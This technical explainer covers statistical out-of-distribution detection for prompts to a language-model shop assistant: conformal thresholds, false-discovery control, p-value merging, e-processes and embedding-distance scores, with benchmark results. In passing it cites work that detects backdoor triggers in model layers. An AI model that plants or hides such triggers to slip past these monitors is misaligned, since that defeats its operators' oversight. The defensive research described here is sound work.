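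The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls this rate. It sorts the p-values of the m prompts from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most r/m times the target. It then flags the r prompts with the smallest p-values.

With ten prompts and a 10% target, the limits are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. Suppose the smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.024 and 0.028, and the other seven are above 0.10. The third p-value is below its limit of 0.03, and no later one is within its limit, so the procedure flags the first three prompts. It flags the second even though its p-value of 0.024 exceeds its own limit of 0.02. A stricter rule that allowed at most a 10% chance of even one false alarm would use a limit of 0.01 for every prompt and flag only the first.

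The usual proof for this procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values in a batch depend on one another because they share a calibration set. If the calibration prompts happen to have low scores, all the new prompts look more unusual than they should and get p-values that are too low. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive regression dependence, which roughly means that when one ordinary prompt has a higher p-value, the others are more likely to have high p-values too. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli had already shown that under this kind of dependence, the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below the target multiplied by the share of ordinary prompts in the batch. If 80% of the prompts are ordinary, a 10% target gives a rate of at most 8%.

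The result requires the ordinary prompts in the batch to be independent of one another and of the calibration set. It again holds on average over calibration sets. An operator who wants a guarantee for one particular set can use the corrected p-values, which are independent once the calibration set is fixed.

Other ways of combining the p-values in a batch can produce far too many false alarms. Fisher's combination test sums −2 log p over the batch to test whether it contains any outliers. The p-values of two ordinary prompts have a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), but these correlations add up across a large batch. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test with a nominal 5% error rate has an actual error rate of about 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. Bates and colleagues give a version of the test that corrects for this.

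Large batches also need large calibration sets. Suppose one of 1,000 prompts is a clear outlier and the other 999 have unremarkable p-values. To flag the outlier at a 10% target, the procedure needs a p-value of at most 0.1/1000, or 0.0001. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration prompts is 1/(n + 1), so the shop would need at least 9,999 of them, however strange the outlier is. With the Simes correction at δ = 0.1, it would need about 46,000.

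Groups of outliers are easier to flag than single ones. If 20 of the 1,000 prompts scored higher than every calibration prompt, the limit for the 20th p-value would be 0.002, and 499 calibration prompts would be enough to flag all 20. The procedure is therefore better for finding a new kind of request that many customers are making than for finding a single odd request. It also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so it is useful for reviewing logs but not for deciding whether to answer a waiting customer.

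### Combining several scores for one prompt

A detector may compute several p-values for the same prompt. Gupta and colleagues compute one at each of three model layers, because different layers may represent different aspects of a question. All three test the same hypothesis, that the prompt is in-distribution, and the detector has to merge them into one.

The average of valid p-values is not always a valid p-value. Suppose p₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and p₂ equals 0.05 − p₁ when p₁ is at most 0.05 and equals p₁ otherwise. Then p₂ is also uniform, so both are valid p-values. But their average is 0.025 whenever p₁ is at most 0.05, which happens 5% of the time, so an average of 0.025 can only count as a p-value of 0.05. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, credit Ludger Rüschendorf with the result that twice the average is always a valid p-value, and that no smaller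 factor works for every kind of dependence.

The smallest of K p-values must be multiplied by K (the Bonferroni method), because the chance that at least one of them is at or below ε/K is at most K × ε/K, or ε. Vovk and Wang also discuss rules based on the geometric mean, which must be multiplied by e (about 2.72), and the harmonic mean, which is K divided by the sum of the reciprocals 1/p.

Gupta and colleagues give ln K as the factor for the harmonic mean of K p-values and cite Vovk and Wang for it. However, Vovk and Wang state that ln K is only an approximation for very large K and isn't valid for any finite number of p-values. For example, ln K is 0.69 when K = 2, and multiplying by a number below 1 would make the merged p-value too small even if the two p-values were always identical. Vovk and Wang prove that e ln K is valid for K above 2, which gives a factor of 2.99 for three layers.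 Solving their equation for the exact factor gives about 2.75 for K = 3, while ln 3 is only 1.10. Under the worst kind of dependence, using ln 3 with a nominal 5% target would allow a false-alarm rate of about 12.5%.

The table applies these rules to two invented prompts, each with three p-values.

| Merging rule | 0.01, 0.02, 0.30 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × arithmetic mean | 0.220 | 0.047 |
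| e × geometric mean | 0.106 | 0.062 |
| 2.75 × harmonic mean | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| 3 × minimum | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| ln 3 × harmonic mean (not valid) | 0.021 | 0.025 |

At a 5% target, the valid harmonic rule flags neither prompt, while the invalid one flags both. The minimum works best when one or two layers give strong evidence and another gives none, and the arithmetic mean when all layers give moderate evidence. An operator has to choose the rule in advance, because picking whichever gives the lowest result for each prompt would invalidate the guarantee.

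The mistake does not affect Gupta and colleagues' main results, which use twice the arithmetic mean, or their AUROC for the harmonic mean, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. It would matter to anyone who used the harmonic rule to set a threshold. The actual false-alarm rate might still be close to the target, since the worst-case dependence is contrived. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, show that under mild dependence the unadjusted harmonic mean becomes accurate as the target approaches zero. But the operator would then have to assume that the dependence between layers is mild, which is hard to check.

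Rules that allow for any dependence are often stricter than necessary. If three layers always gave the same p-value, the Bonferroni method would have a false-alarm rate of only 1.7% at a 5% target, so it would miss some unusual prompts. Chen and colleagues call this loss the price for validity.

Better rules exist for p-values that are exchangeable, as they might be if an operator repeated the procedure on several random splits of the data. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) includes one in its table of merging rules that takes the mean of the first p-value, of the first two, of the first three and so on, then doubles the lowest mean. The layers of a model have a fixed order and different roles, so their p-values need not be exchangeable.

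*Combining exchangeable p-values* (2024) shows that the existing rules for combining arbitrarily dependent p-values all follow from one construction. The construction converts each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the prompt is in-distribution. Large e-values are evidence that the prompt is not in-distribution. The average of several e-values also has an expected value of at most 1, however they depend on one another. A detector can therefore flag a prompt when this average reaches 1/ε, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most ε if the prompt is in-distribution.

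### Evidence from a stream of prompts

E-values are also useful for detecting a change in the traffic as a whole. The shop normally gets a few flags a day, but if a partner site starts sending it people with medical questions, the share of flagged prompts will rise. The operator would like to check for this after every prompt, but repeating an ordinary 1% test that often would raise the probability of an eventual false alarm far above 1%.

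Li, Wang and colleagues use an e-process, a running total of evidence that an operator may check at any time. The total starts at 1. After each prompt, the system multiplies it by

- p₁/ε if the detector flagged the prompt
- (1 − p₁)/(1 − ε) if it did not.

Here ε is the highest share of inputs that the system should flag in ordinary traffic, and p₁ is the higher share that the operator expects after a change. The operator sets p₁ in advance. The system raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/a, where a is the tolerated probability of ever raising a false alarm.

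Their default settings are ε = 0.05, p₁ = 0.3 and a = 0.01. With these settings, each flagged prompt multiplies the total by 6, each unflagged prompt multiplies it by 0.737, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 100. Starting from 1, three flags in a row raise the total to 6, 36 and then 216, which sets off the alarm. If the detector flags 30% of prompts, the alarm takes about 14 prompts on average to go off, ignoring any overshoot past 100.

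To see why false alarms are rare, let q be the probability that the detector flags the next prompt, given everything that has happened so far. The expected multiplier is

q × p₁/ε + (1 − q) × (1 − p₁)/(1 − ε).

If q equals ε, the expected multiplier is p₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1. Since a flag has the larger multiplier, a lower q gives a lower expected multiplier. So as long as q never exceeds ε, the expected total after the next prompt is at most the current total. A process with this property is called a supermartingale.

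Suppose the operator stops as soon as the total reaches 100. Because the total starts at 1 and never grows on average, its expected value when the operator stops is at most 1. If the chance of reaching 100 were more than 1%, this expected value would exceed 1, so the chance is at most 1%. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however long the stream is and however often the operator checks the total.

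The choice of p₁ determines which changes the e-process can detect. With the default settings, the total grows in the long run only if the detector flags more than about 14.6% of prompts. If the share of flagged prompts rose from 5% to 10%, the total would still shrink and the system would probably never raise an alarm. With p₁ = 0.1, the total would grow at any share above about 7.2%, but a large change would take longer to detect because each flag would only double the total.

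A long quiet period also slows detection. If the detector flags 50 of the first 1,000 prompts, as expected, the total falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰. If the share of flags then rose to 30%, the system would need about 630 more prompts to raise an alarm, compared with 14 after a restart. The operator can restart the total every day, but each restart adds another 1% chance of a false alarm.

### Does the conformal threshold satisfy the e-process?

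The supermartingale argument holds only if q is at most ε for the specific threshold the shop is using. Split conformal calibration ensures this only on average over calibration sets. Li, Wang and colleagues assume it holds for the fixed threshold, so their proof is correct, but ordinary traffic may not satisfy that assumption, and then the 1% bound on false alarms does not apply. They set ε to the target plus 1/(n + 1), but with 1,000 calibration prompts this raises it only from 5% to 5.1%, while the realised rate can easily be 6%.

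How much this matters depends on the realised rate. The table gives the chance that the default e-process, with ε = 0.05, ever raises an alarm on independent ordinary prompts. It gives ranges because the exact chance depends on how far the last flag takes the total past 100, and that flag can take the total as high as 600. The ranges come from applying the same stopping argument to a suitable power of the total.

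| Realised false-alarm rate per prompt | Chance of ever raising a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% to 1% |
| 6.4% | 0.6% to 2.6% |
| 10% | 8% to 17% |
| 15% | 100% |

With 1,000 calibration prompts, the realised rate is rarely above 6.4%, so the effect is small and the overshoot may offset it. With 100, the rate exceeds 10% for about 2% of calibration sets. The problem is also worse for a more sensitive e-process. With p₁ = 0.1, a false alarm is eventually certain if the realised rate is above 7.2%, which happens for about one in seven calibration sets of 100 prompts.

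The conditional correction fixes this by bounding the realised rate for the threshold in use. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the shop can move the threshold from the 50th-highest calibration score to the 35th-highest. Under the Beta distribution, the realised rate then has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 5%. If the rate stays at or below 5%, the e-process has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so its total false-alarm risk is at most 2%.

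A higher threshold also makes the detector catch fewer unusual prompts. To keep the 50th-highest score as the threshold, the shop can instead use a larger ε in the e-process. The realised rate for that threshold is below 6.8% for at least 99% of calibration sets, so setting ε to 0.068 gives the same 2% risk. Each flag would then multiply the total by 4.4 instead of 6, and the system would need more prompts to detect a real change.

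## How is distance in embedding space turned into an anomaly score?

A conformal threshold limits false alarms for any score, but the number of unsupported requests the shop catches depends on which score it chooses. Most scores start from the embeddings of the reference prompts, which form a cloud of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. These scores measure how far a new prompt's embedding lies from the cloud. There are several ways to measure this distance, because the cloud is wider in some directions than in others and may consist of separate clumps.

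### Distance from the average prompt

The simplest scores compare the new embedding z with the average μ of the reference embeddings. Cosine distance uses only the angle between the two:

cosine distance = 1 − (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖).

The score is 0 when z and μ point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The operator has to estimate only the average, so a small reference set may be enough. But the shop's average combines delivery, return, payment and account questions, and real prompts may not lie near it. A question about something else could therefore get a lower score than an ordinary delivery question.

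Cosine distance also takes no account of how widely the reference prompts vary in each direction. Neither does Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance ‖z − μ‖. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together:

MD²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + …

The second form uses the principal directions of the cloud, along which the reference data are uncorrelated. Here l_d is the deviation of z from the average along direction d, and λ_d is the variance of the reference data along d.

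Suppose the embeddings have only two dimensions, with the average at (0, 0), a variance of 100 in the first direction and a variance of 1 in the second. The standard deviations are then 10 and 1.

| Point | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (60, 0) | 60 | 6 | 0 |

Euclidean distance ranks (10, 0) as more unusual than (0, 5). But a deviation of 10 is ordinary in the first direction, while a deviation of 5 in the second is five standard deviations. Mahalanobis distance therefore reverses the order. (The last column is for a score described further on.)

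Mahalanobis distance also adjusts for correlation. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Euclidean distance counts the shared part of two correlated features twice, so one change that moves both gets too much weight.

Kimin Lee and colleagues brought this score to neural networks in 2018, for image classifiers. They gave each class its own mean, estimated one covariance matrix for all the classes, and used the distance to the nearest class mean as the score. The shop could do the same with its four topics, which would solve the problem of the blended average but require topic labels for its reference prompts. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a language-model version that uses a single mean and needs no labels.

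### Subtracting a background

Mahalanobis distance can miss a difference between in-distribution and OOD inputs because it also counts directions in which they don't differ, as in Li, Lu and colleagues' experiments. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined this problem using two closely related sets of small photographs. The OOD photographs deviated more than the in-distribution ones in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but both sets deviated about equally in the remaining directions. Those remaining directions contributed much of the total distance and obscured the difference, so the AUROC was only 0.75.

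Their fix, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance:

relative score = smallest over topics k of [MD²ₖ(z) − MD²₀(z)].

MD₀ is the distance to a background distribution, which Ren and colleagues fit to all the training data without regard to class. Apart from constants, the difference is a log-likelihood ratio comparing how well the background and topic distributions fit the embedding. In directions where the topics look like the background, the contributions to the two distances cancel out.

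Suppose the shop has equal numbers of delivery prompts, centred at (−10, 0), and payment prompts, centred at (10, 0). The variance within each topic is 1 in both directions. The variance across all the prompts together is 101 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

| Embedding | Squared distance to nearest topic | Squared distance to background | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3), a payment question in odd wording | 9 | 9.99 | −0.99 |
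| (0, 0), between the topics | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| (10, 50), extreme in the second direction only | 2,500 | 2,500.99 | −0.99 |

The relative score is unaffected by the odd wording and flags the point between the topics, as the shop would want. But it is as low for the third embedding as for the first, even though the third has a far larger plain Mahalanobis distance than either of the others. An operator who expects both near and far inputs might therefore want to use both distances.

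With a single class, the topic and the background are the same distribution, so the relative score is always zero. When Ren and colleagues applied the score to summarization and translation models in 2022, they avoided this by fitting the background to a broad collection of other text. A team without topic labels could do the same. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the relative score still relies on statistical assumptions that often fail on varied data, and that it works less well in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate.

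On the photographs, the relative score raised the AUROC to 0.81. The gain was larger on CLINC, a set of short requests to a digital assistant, where the OOD requests had intents the assistant did not support. With embeddings from BERT, an older language model, the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.920. After the researchers fine-tuned BERT on the supported intents, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.979 and the relative version 0.976. The relative score no longer helped, probably because fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant variation.

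### Distance to the nearest examples

A detector can also skip the averages. The k-nearest-neighbour score extends the distance to the nearest reference prompt by using the k-th closest one instead:

score = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

Detectors often scale all embeddings to length 1 before measuring distance. The squared Euclidean distance between two such embeddings is 2(1 − cosine similarity), so Euclidean and cosine distance to the k-th neighbour rank prompts in the same order.

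The score doesn't assume that the reference embeddings form a particular shape, and it handles several topics without labels. A larger k makes it less sensitive to mistakes in the reference set. With k = 1, a single stray medical question in the set could make later questions like it look ordinary, while with k = 5 it would take five such questions.

Nearest-neighbour distance fails when some supported topics are much more densely covered than others. Suppose the shop has thousands of nearly identical delivery questions and only a few dozen account questions, all different. An ordinary account question may lie further from its neighbours than an unsupported delivery request, in which case no threshold could accept the account question and flag the delivery request. The local outlier factor, a related score, reduces this problem by comparing the density around the new point with the density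 around its neighbours.

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) adjusts for density differently. The method compares the distance to the nearest training example with held-out distances from each class and uses the most cautious result. If the distance exceeds all the held-out distances, the classifier gives every answer the same probability.

### Reconstruction error and a learned boundary

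Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference embeddings vary most. A detector keeps the first m of these directions, reconstructs each embedding from them alone, and uses what is lost as the score:

reconstruction error = l²ₘ₊₁ + l²ₘ₊₂ + … + l²_D,

where D is the number of dimensions. The reasoning is that ordinary prompts differ from one another in a limited number of ways, so an embedding that needs other directions is suspicious. In the first two-dimensional example, a detector that keeps only the first direction gives (0, 5) a squared error of 25. It gives (60, 0) an error of zero, although that point is six standard deviations from the average.

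A detector that kept the first 120 directions would fail in the same way on the photographs that Ren and colleagues tested, because it would discard the entire difference. Other anomalies appear in the directions PCA leaves over. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for inputs that trigger misbehaviour, including backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model). It finds the clearest signals in dimensions where normal inputs vary little. An operator who does not know what kind of anomaly to expect therefore has no safe choice of m.

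A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) learns a boundary around the reference embeddings. The usual version compares a new embedding with the reference embeddings zᵢ through a function that fades with distance:

score = ρ − [α₁ exp(−γ‖z − z₁‖²) + α₂ exp(−γ‖z − z₂‖²) + …].

Training sets the weights αᵢ, which add up to 1, and the offset ρ. Most weights are usually zero, so the score depends only on the examples near the boundary. The setting ν limits the share of reference examples that may fall outside the boundary. That limit does not guarantee a false-alarm rate for new prompts, so the shop would still need a conformal threshold.

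The score depends heavily on γ, which controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. If γ is too large, every exponential is close to zero for any new prompt, so ordinary and unusual prompts all score about ρ. If γ is very small, the score behaves like Euclidean distance from a weighted average, and the boundary can no longer form separate regions around different topics.

Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, trained one-class SVMs on hidden states from two models with about 3 billion parameters each. The in-distribution texts concerned AI and machine learning, and one of the OOD questions asked for a margarita recipe. Some layers separated in-distribution from OOD texts very well, and others did not. Pan calls the study exploratory. It used only 20 examples for training and 20 for the final test, and Pan chose the threshold using labelled OOD examples.

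### What changes in a thousand dimensions

In a thousand dimensions, a bell-shaped cloud of points is effectively a thin shell with almost no points near the centre, whereas in two dimensions most points lie fairly near it. If a point has 1,024 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,024 squares that average 1 each. That sum averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of only √2048, or about 45. The distance itself is therefore close to 32, and for 90% of points it is between 30.8 and 33.2.

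If the anomaly score is the distance from the centre, an embedding exactly at the centre gets the lowest possible score, although real prompts almost never lie there. An operator who wants to flag such inputs can instead score the absolute difference between the distance and its typical value.

The shell also explains why a large deviation in one direction can go unnoticed. An input five standard deviations from the average, like the point (0, 5), stands out in two dimensions, but in 1,024 dimensions the deviation adds only 25 to a squared distance that already varies by about 45 between ordinary prompts. The AUROC for such inputs would be about 0.65, compared with more than 0.999 for a detector that measured only the relevant direction.

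Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (*Trust The Typical*, 2026) looked for the shell in real embeddings. Their full detector uses features of each prompt's neighbourhood, but they first measured plain distances for 10,000 safe texts with 1,024-dimensional embeddings. The distances followed the theoretical curve closely, and 90% of the texts lay in a narrow band around the average distance. On a set of 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, Euclidean distance from the average safe embedding had an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.944.

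If the safe embeddings had varied equally in all directions, Mahalanobis distance would have been Euclidean distance divided by a constant, and the two AUROCs would have been identical. They were not, so the safe embeddings must have varied much more in some directions than in others, as in the two-dimensional example. The fit to the theoretical curve is only weak evidence against this, because with so many dimensions the curve is almost normal, and many different distributions of embeddings could produce a curve like that.

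#### Estimating the covariance matrix

Mahalanobis distance needs a lot of data to estimate the covariance matrix Σ well. For embeddings with 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If the shop has only 1,000 reference prompts, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,097 directions, and the distance is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

The distance can be calculated when there are more prompts than dimensions, but it may still be inaccurate. With 4,096 prompts in 1,024 dimensions, and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the estimated variances would range from about 0.25 to 2.25. The distance would then exaggerate deviations in directions where the estimated variance was too low.

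The estimate of Σ also overfits the examples used to compute it. With 10,000 normally distributed examples in 1,024 dimensions, the average squared distance is 1,024 for those examples but about 1,141 for new ones. A threshold that flagged 5% of the original examples would flag about 80% of new ordinary prompts. This is another reason to keep the calibration set separate from the examples used to estimate Σ.

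Shrinkage makes the estimate more stable by mixing it with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

shrunk Σ = (1 − w) × estimated Σ + w × (average variance) × identity matrix.

With w = 0.1, the variances of 100 and 1 in the two-dimensional example become 95.05 and 5.95. The distance of (0, 5) falls from 5 to 2.05, while that of (10, 0) stays at about 1. With w = 1, the score ranks inputs exactly as Euclidean distance does. The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses w from the data.

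An alternative is to estimate only the variance of each coordinate and ignore the correlations. This needs far fewer examples, but it again counts correlated coordinates more than once. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* takes this approach within each layer, then uses Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage to combine the much smaller set of layer scores.

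#### Embeddings in a narrow cone

Cosine distance needs no covariance matrix, but it is harder to use with some models because their embeddings all point in nearly the same direction, forming a narrow cone. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) measured this by the average cosine similarity between pairs of sentences. On the CLINC requests, the average was 0.999 for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and 0.47 for LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

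In a cone this narrow, each embedding is the sum of a long shared part of length c and a short part r that differs between texts. If r is at right angles to the shared part, the cosine distance from the average is roughly ‖r‖²/(2c²). These small distances need not matter, since the calibration scores are just as small, though 16-bit arithmetic would round many of them to the same value. More seriously, the score behaves like Euclidean distance across the cone, so the directions with the largest variance dominate it whether or not they are informative. Mahalanobis distance avoids this because it subtracts the average and rescales each direction.

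Liu and colleagues argue that cosine distance works well on LLaMA's embeddings because they are more widely spread. Their results only partly support this explanation. On RoBERTa's embeddings, which lie in a narrow cone, cosine distance did worse than Mahalanobis distance when film reviews were the in-distribution texts (AUROC 0.919 against 0.971). But when newsgroup posts were the in-distribution texts, both distances reached 0.998.

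### Which embedding to measure

A team that uses a language model through an API may not have access to its hidden states, and would then need a separate embedding model. Such models are usually trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, which is what a distance score requires. Ganguly and colleagues use three of them, including Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. A team that runs its own model can use the hidden states the model already computes. But, as Liu and colleagues point out, these states are specialised for predicting the next token, so two prompts might lie close together because similar words are likely to follow them.

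Researchers do not agree on which layer is best. Liu and colleagues use the last token's state just before the output layer. *LPDS* (2026), which applies Mahalanobis distance to a model's responses, averages the states about two-thirds of the way through the model, a choice based on initial experiments. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* finds that backdoor signals are strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in late layers of Gemma-2, so it monitors every layer. The signal from an unsupported request may appear in different layers from these. The shop could compare layers on sample OOD requests, though this helps only if later ones resemble the samples.

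#### Pretrained or fine-tuned

Researchers once routinely fine-tuned a model on in-distribution data before measuring distances. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) questioned this practice in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* They first used pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning, with newsgroup posts as the in-distribution texts. Mahalanobis distance separated these posts from OOD texts in seven other datasets with an AUROC between 0.990 and 1.000. After they fine-tuned the model to classify the posts by topic, the AUROC fell to between 0.945 and 0.981.

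Their explanation is that general pretraining gathers the texts of one domain into one cluster, well away from other domains. Fine-tuning splits this cluster into a separate one for each class, and texts from other domains end up in the gaps between them.

The results were reversed when the in-distribution and OOD text came from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues split a set of news items by category, treating some categories as in-distribution and the rest as OOD. Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.550 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.816. Fine-tuning raised them to 0.877 and 0.925. For the shop, this suggests that general embeddings may be enough to catch a medical question, but catching a request to track another company's parcel may require a model trained to tell such intents apart.

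*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* compares a text's probability under a pretrained model with its probability under the fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning on shop conversations has made a prompt much more probable, the prompt probably resembles those conversations. The pretrained model provides a background, much as the second distribution does in relative Mahalanobis distance.

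### Do the older findings hold for larger models?

Most of the early work on text used models in the BERT family. Liu and colleagues credit a 2021 study by Podolskiy and others with showing that the Gaussian assumption behind Mahalanobis distance suits BERT's embeddings, and that the score gave the best results on unsupported intents. Liu's group then tested whether such findings carry over to LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, which are now old but far larger than BERT.

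Detecting far OOD texts did not require training the models further. With film reviews or newsgroup posts as the in-distribution texts, both Mahalanobis and cosine distance had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size. Scores based on the models' confidence in their own labels did much worse, with AUROCs as low as 0.37. This agrees with Uppaal and colleagues' finding that general pretraining is enough to separate domains.

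The near-OOD tests used banking and travel requests from CLINC and treated half of the intents in each domain as OOD. For Mahalanobis distance on the banking requests, the AUROC was 0.896 with the 7B model, 0.905 with 13B, 0.895 with 30B and 0.951 with 65B. Almost all of the improvement came from the largest model, so these results do not show steady improvement with size. Even with the 65B model, a threshold that accepted 95% of supported banking requests also accepted 25.5% of unsupported ones.

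Fine-tuning improved detection more than increasing model size did. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model to write out the name of each supported intent, its AUROC on banking requests rose to 0.958, slightly above that of the 65B model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did not harm far-OOD detection here, unlike in Uppaal and colleagues' experiments, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the form of training. When they instead added a classifier to the end of the model, detection was worse, especially with the distance scores. The older warning about fine-tuning therefore seems to apply mainly to training with an added classifier.

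Liu and colleagues conclude that cosine distance outperforms the other scores, but the results depend on how much data is available. Without fine-tuning, and with a full set of in-distribution examples, Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC in 10 of their 16 comparisons and cosine distance in 5, usually by a small margin. Cosine distance was clearly better after fine-tuning on very few examples. With one example per class, its AUROC on banking requests was 0.905, while that of Mahalanobis distance was 0.5, because variance can't be estimated from a single example per class. With five examples per class, the figures were 0.962 and 0.863. Their cosine score follows earlier work in comparing each input with the most similar in-distribution example, so it is closer to a nearest-neighbour score than to the distance from the average.

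Lowering a model's numerical precision to save memory can also weaken detection. Storing LLaMA-7B's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on film reviews from 0.991 to 0.955, while using 16 bits lowered it only to 0.990.

### Comparing detectors across many embeddings

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) compared a wider range of detectors and embeddings on twelve anomaly-detection tasks, built from eight collections of news, reviews, emails, text messages, paper abstracts and encyclopedia entries. The detectors learned only from normal texts. Xiao and Fan tested all 330 combinations of ten general-purpose detectors and 33 embeddings on each task and averaged the results over five runs. The embeddings came from GloVe (an early method with one fixed vector per word), BERT, versions of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral adapted for embedding, and three OpenAI embedding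 models. The benchmark does not include Mahalanobis distance or cosine distance to the mean, so it does not show how those two compare with the detectors it tested.

The table gives the average AUROC over the twelve tasks for six of the detectors. The autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild embeddings, so its score is a more flexible version of PCA reconstruction error. An isolation forest scores a text by how few random splits of the data are needed to separate that text from the others.

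| Detector | Average over all embeddings | Best embedding for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.783 | 0.882 |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 0.777 | 0.907 |
| One-class SVM | 0.747 | 0.897 |
| PCA reconstruction error | 0.717 | 0.859 |
| Isolation forest | 0.680 | 0.805 |

Xiao and Fan conclude that deep-learning detectors have no advantage over simpler ones on language-model embeddings, and that nearest-neighbour methods do best on average. The second column of results supports both claims, but each figure in it uses the embedding that performed best on the test data, which a team without labelled examples of unusual prompts could not identify. In the first column, the autoencoder leads two simple neighbour-based scores by about one point, so the main argument for the simpler methods is that they do nearly as well with less effort.

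The choice of embedding made a larger difference. LLaMA-2 adapted only by predicting masked words, and represented by its last token, had an average AUROC of 0.61 over all detectors and tasks, lower than GloVe's 0.66. When it was also trained on labelled pairs to place related texts close together, its average was 0.81, about level with the best embedding in the benchmark. So a large model's embeddings are not automatically good for measuring distance. No embedding was best on every task, but those trained on labelled pairs ranked consistently high. The last token usually worked better than an average over all tokens.

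The benchmark also shows how much the near-perfect results of earlier studies depended on their choice of OOD texts. Uppaal and colleagues distinguished newsgroup posts from other datasets almost without error. Xiao and Fan treated posts from a for-sale newsgroup as anomalies among posts from the other 19, and nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of only 0.746 even with the best embedding. It did far better when the normal texts covered a single narrow subject, reaching at least 0.975 on all five encyclopedia tasks. Some combinations were worse than chance. With one kind of BERT embedding, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.33 on spam text messages, so spam tended to lie closer to the legitimate reference messages than other legitimate messages did.

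Distance scores were also poor at detecting differences in tone. When positive film reviews were treated as normal and negative ones as anomalies, the nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 0.57 on one dataset and 0.69 on another. Two reviews of the same film can have similar embeddings even if one praises it and the other does not.

In a smaller test, Xiao and Fan showed two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters 100 normal examples, then had them rate each text directly. On short film reviews, the models' ratings had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.81, while none of the embedding-based detectors in that test exceeded 0.56. But across all twelve tasks, the ratings averaged only 0.56 and 0.55, against 0.81 for the best embedding-based detector. Newer models would probably give better ratings, but they would still have to process the examples and the new text together, whereas a distance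 score needs only the new text's embedding.

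## How well do these detectors find out-of-scope requests?

With the same 5% target for false alarms, these detectors catch nearly all out-of-scope prompts in some tests and none in others. Distance scores do well when the in-distribution prompts resemble one another and the out-of-scope prompts are on another topic, but badly when only the intent differs. Training a detector on sample out-of-scope requests can help a lot, but mainly if later requests resemble the samples. Much of the evidence comes from *SCOPE*, which reports both how well each score ranks prompts and how many out-of-scope prompts it catches at a threshold fixed in advance.

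### A detector trained on hidden states

The main detector in *SCOPE* uses the hidden states of a frozen model, one whose weights do not change. Building the detector takes four steps.

1. At every layer, fit a logistic regression that separates in-distribution prompts from a sample of OOD prompts. The regression gives each number in the hidden state a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.
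2. Compare the layers by AUROC, using OOD prompts that the regressions have not seen, and keep the best layer.
3. Score a separate calibration set of in-distribution prompts and set the conformal threshold for a 5% false-alarm target.
4. Fix the layer, score and threshold, then test them on new prompts.

Li, Wang and colleagues call this detector the conformal linear gate. In step 2, the layer comparison reuses the in-distribution prompts that trained the regressions. A regression with thousands of weights can fit its own training prompts almost perfectly, so the comparison may favour the wrong layer. This does not affect the false-alarm bound, because the calibration prompts are separate.

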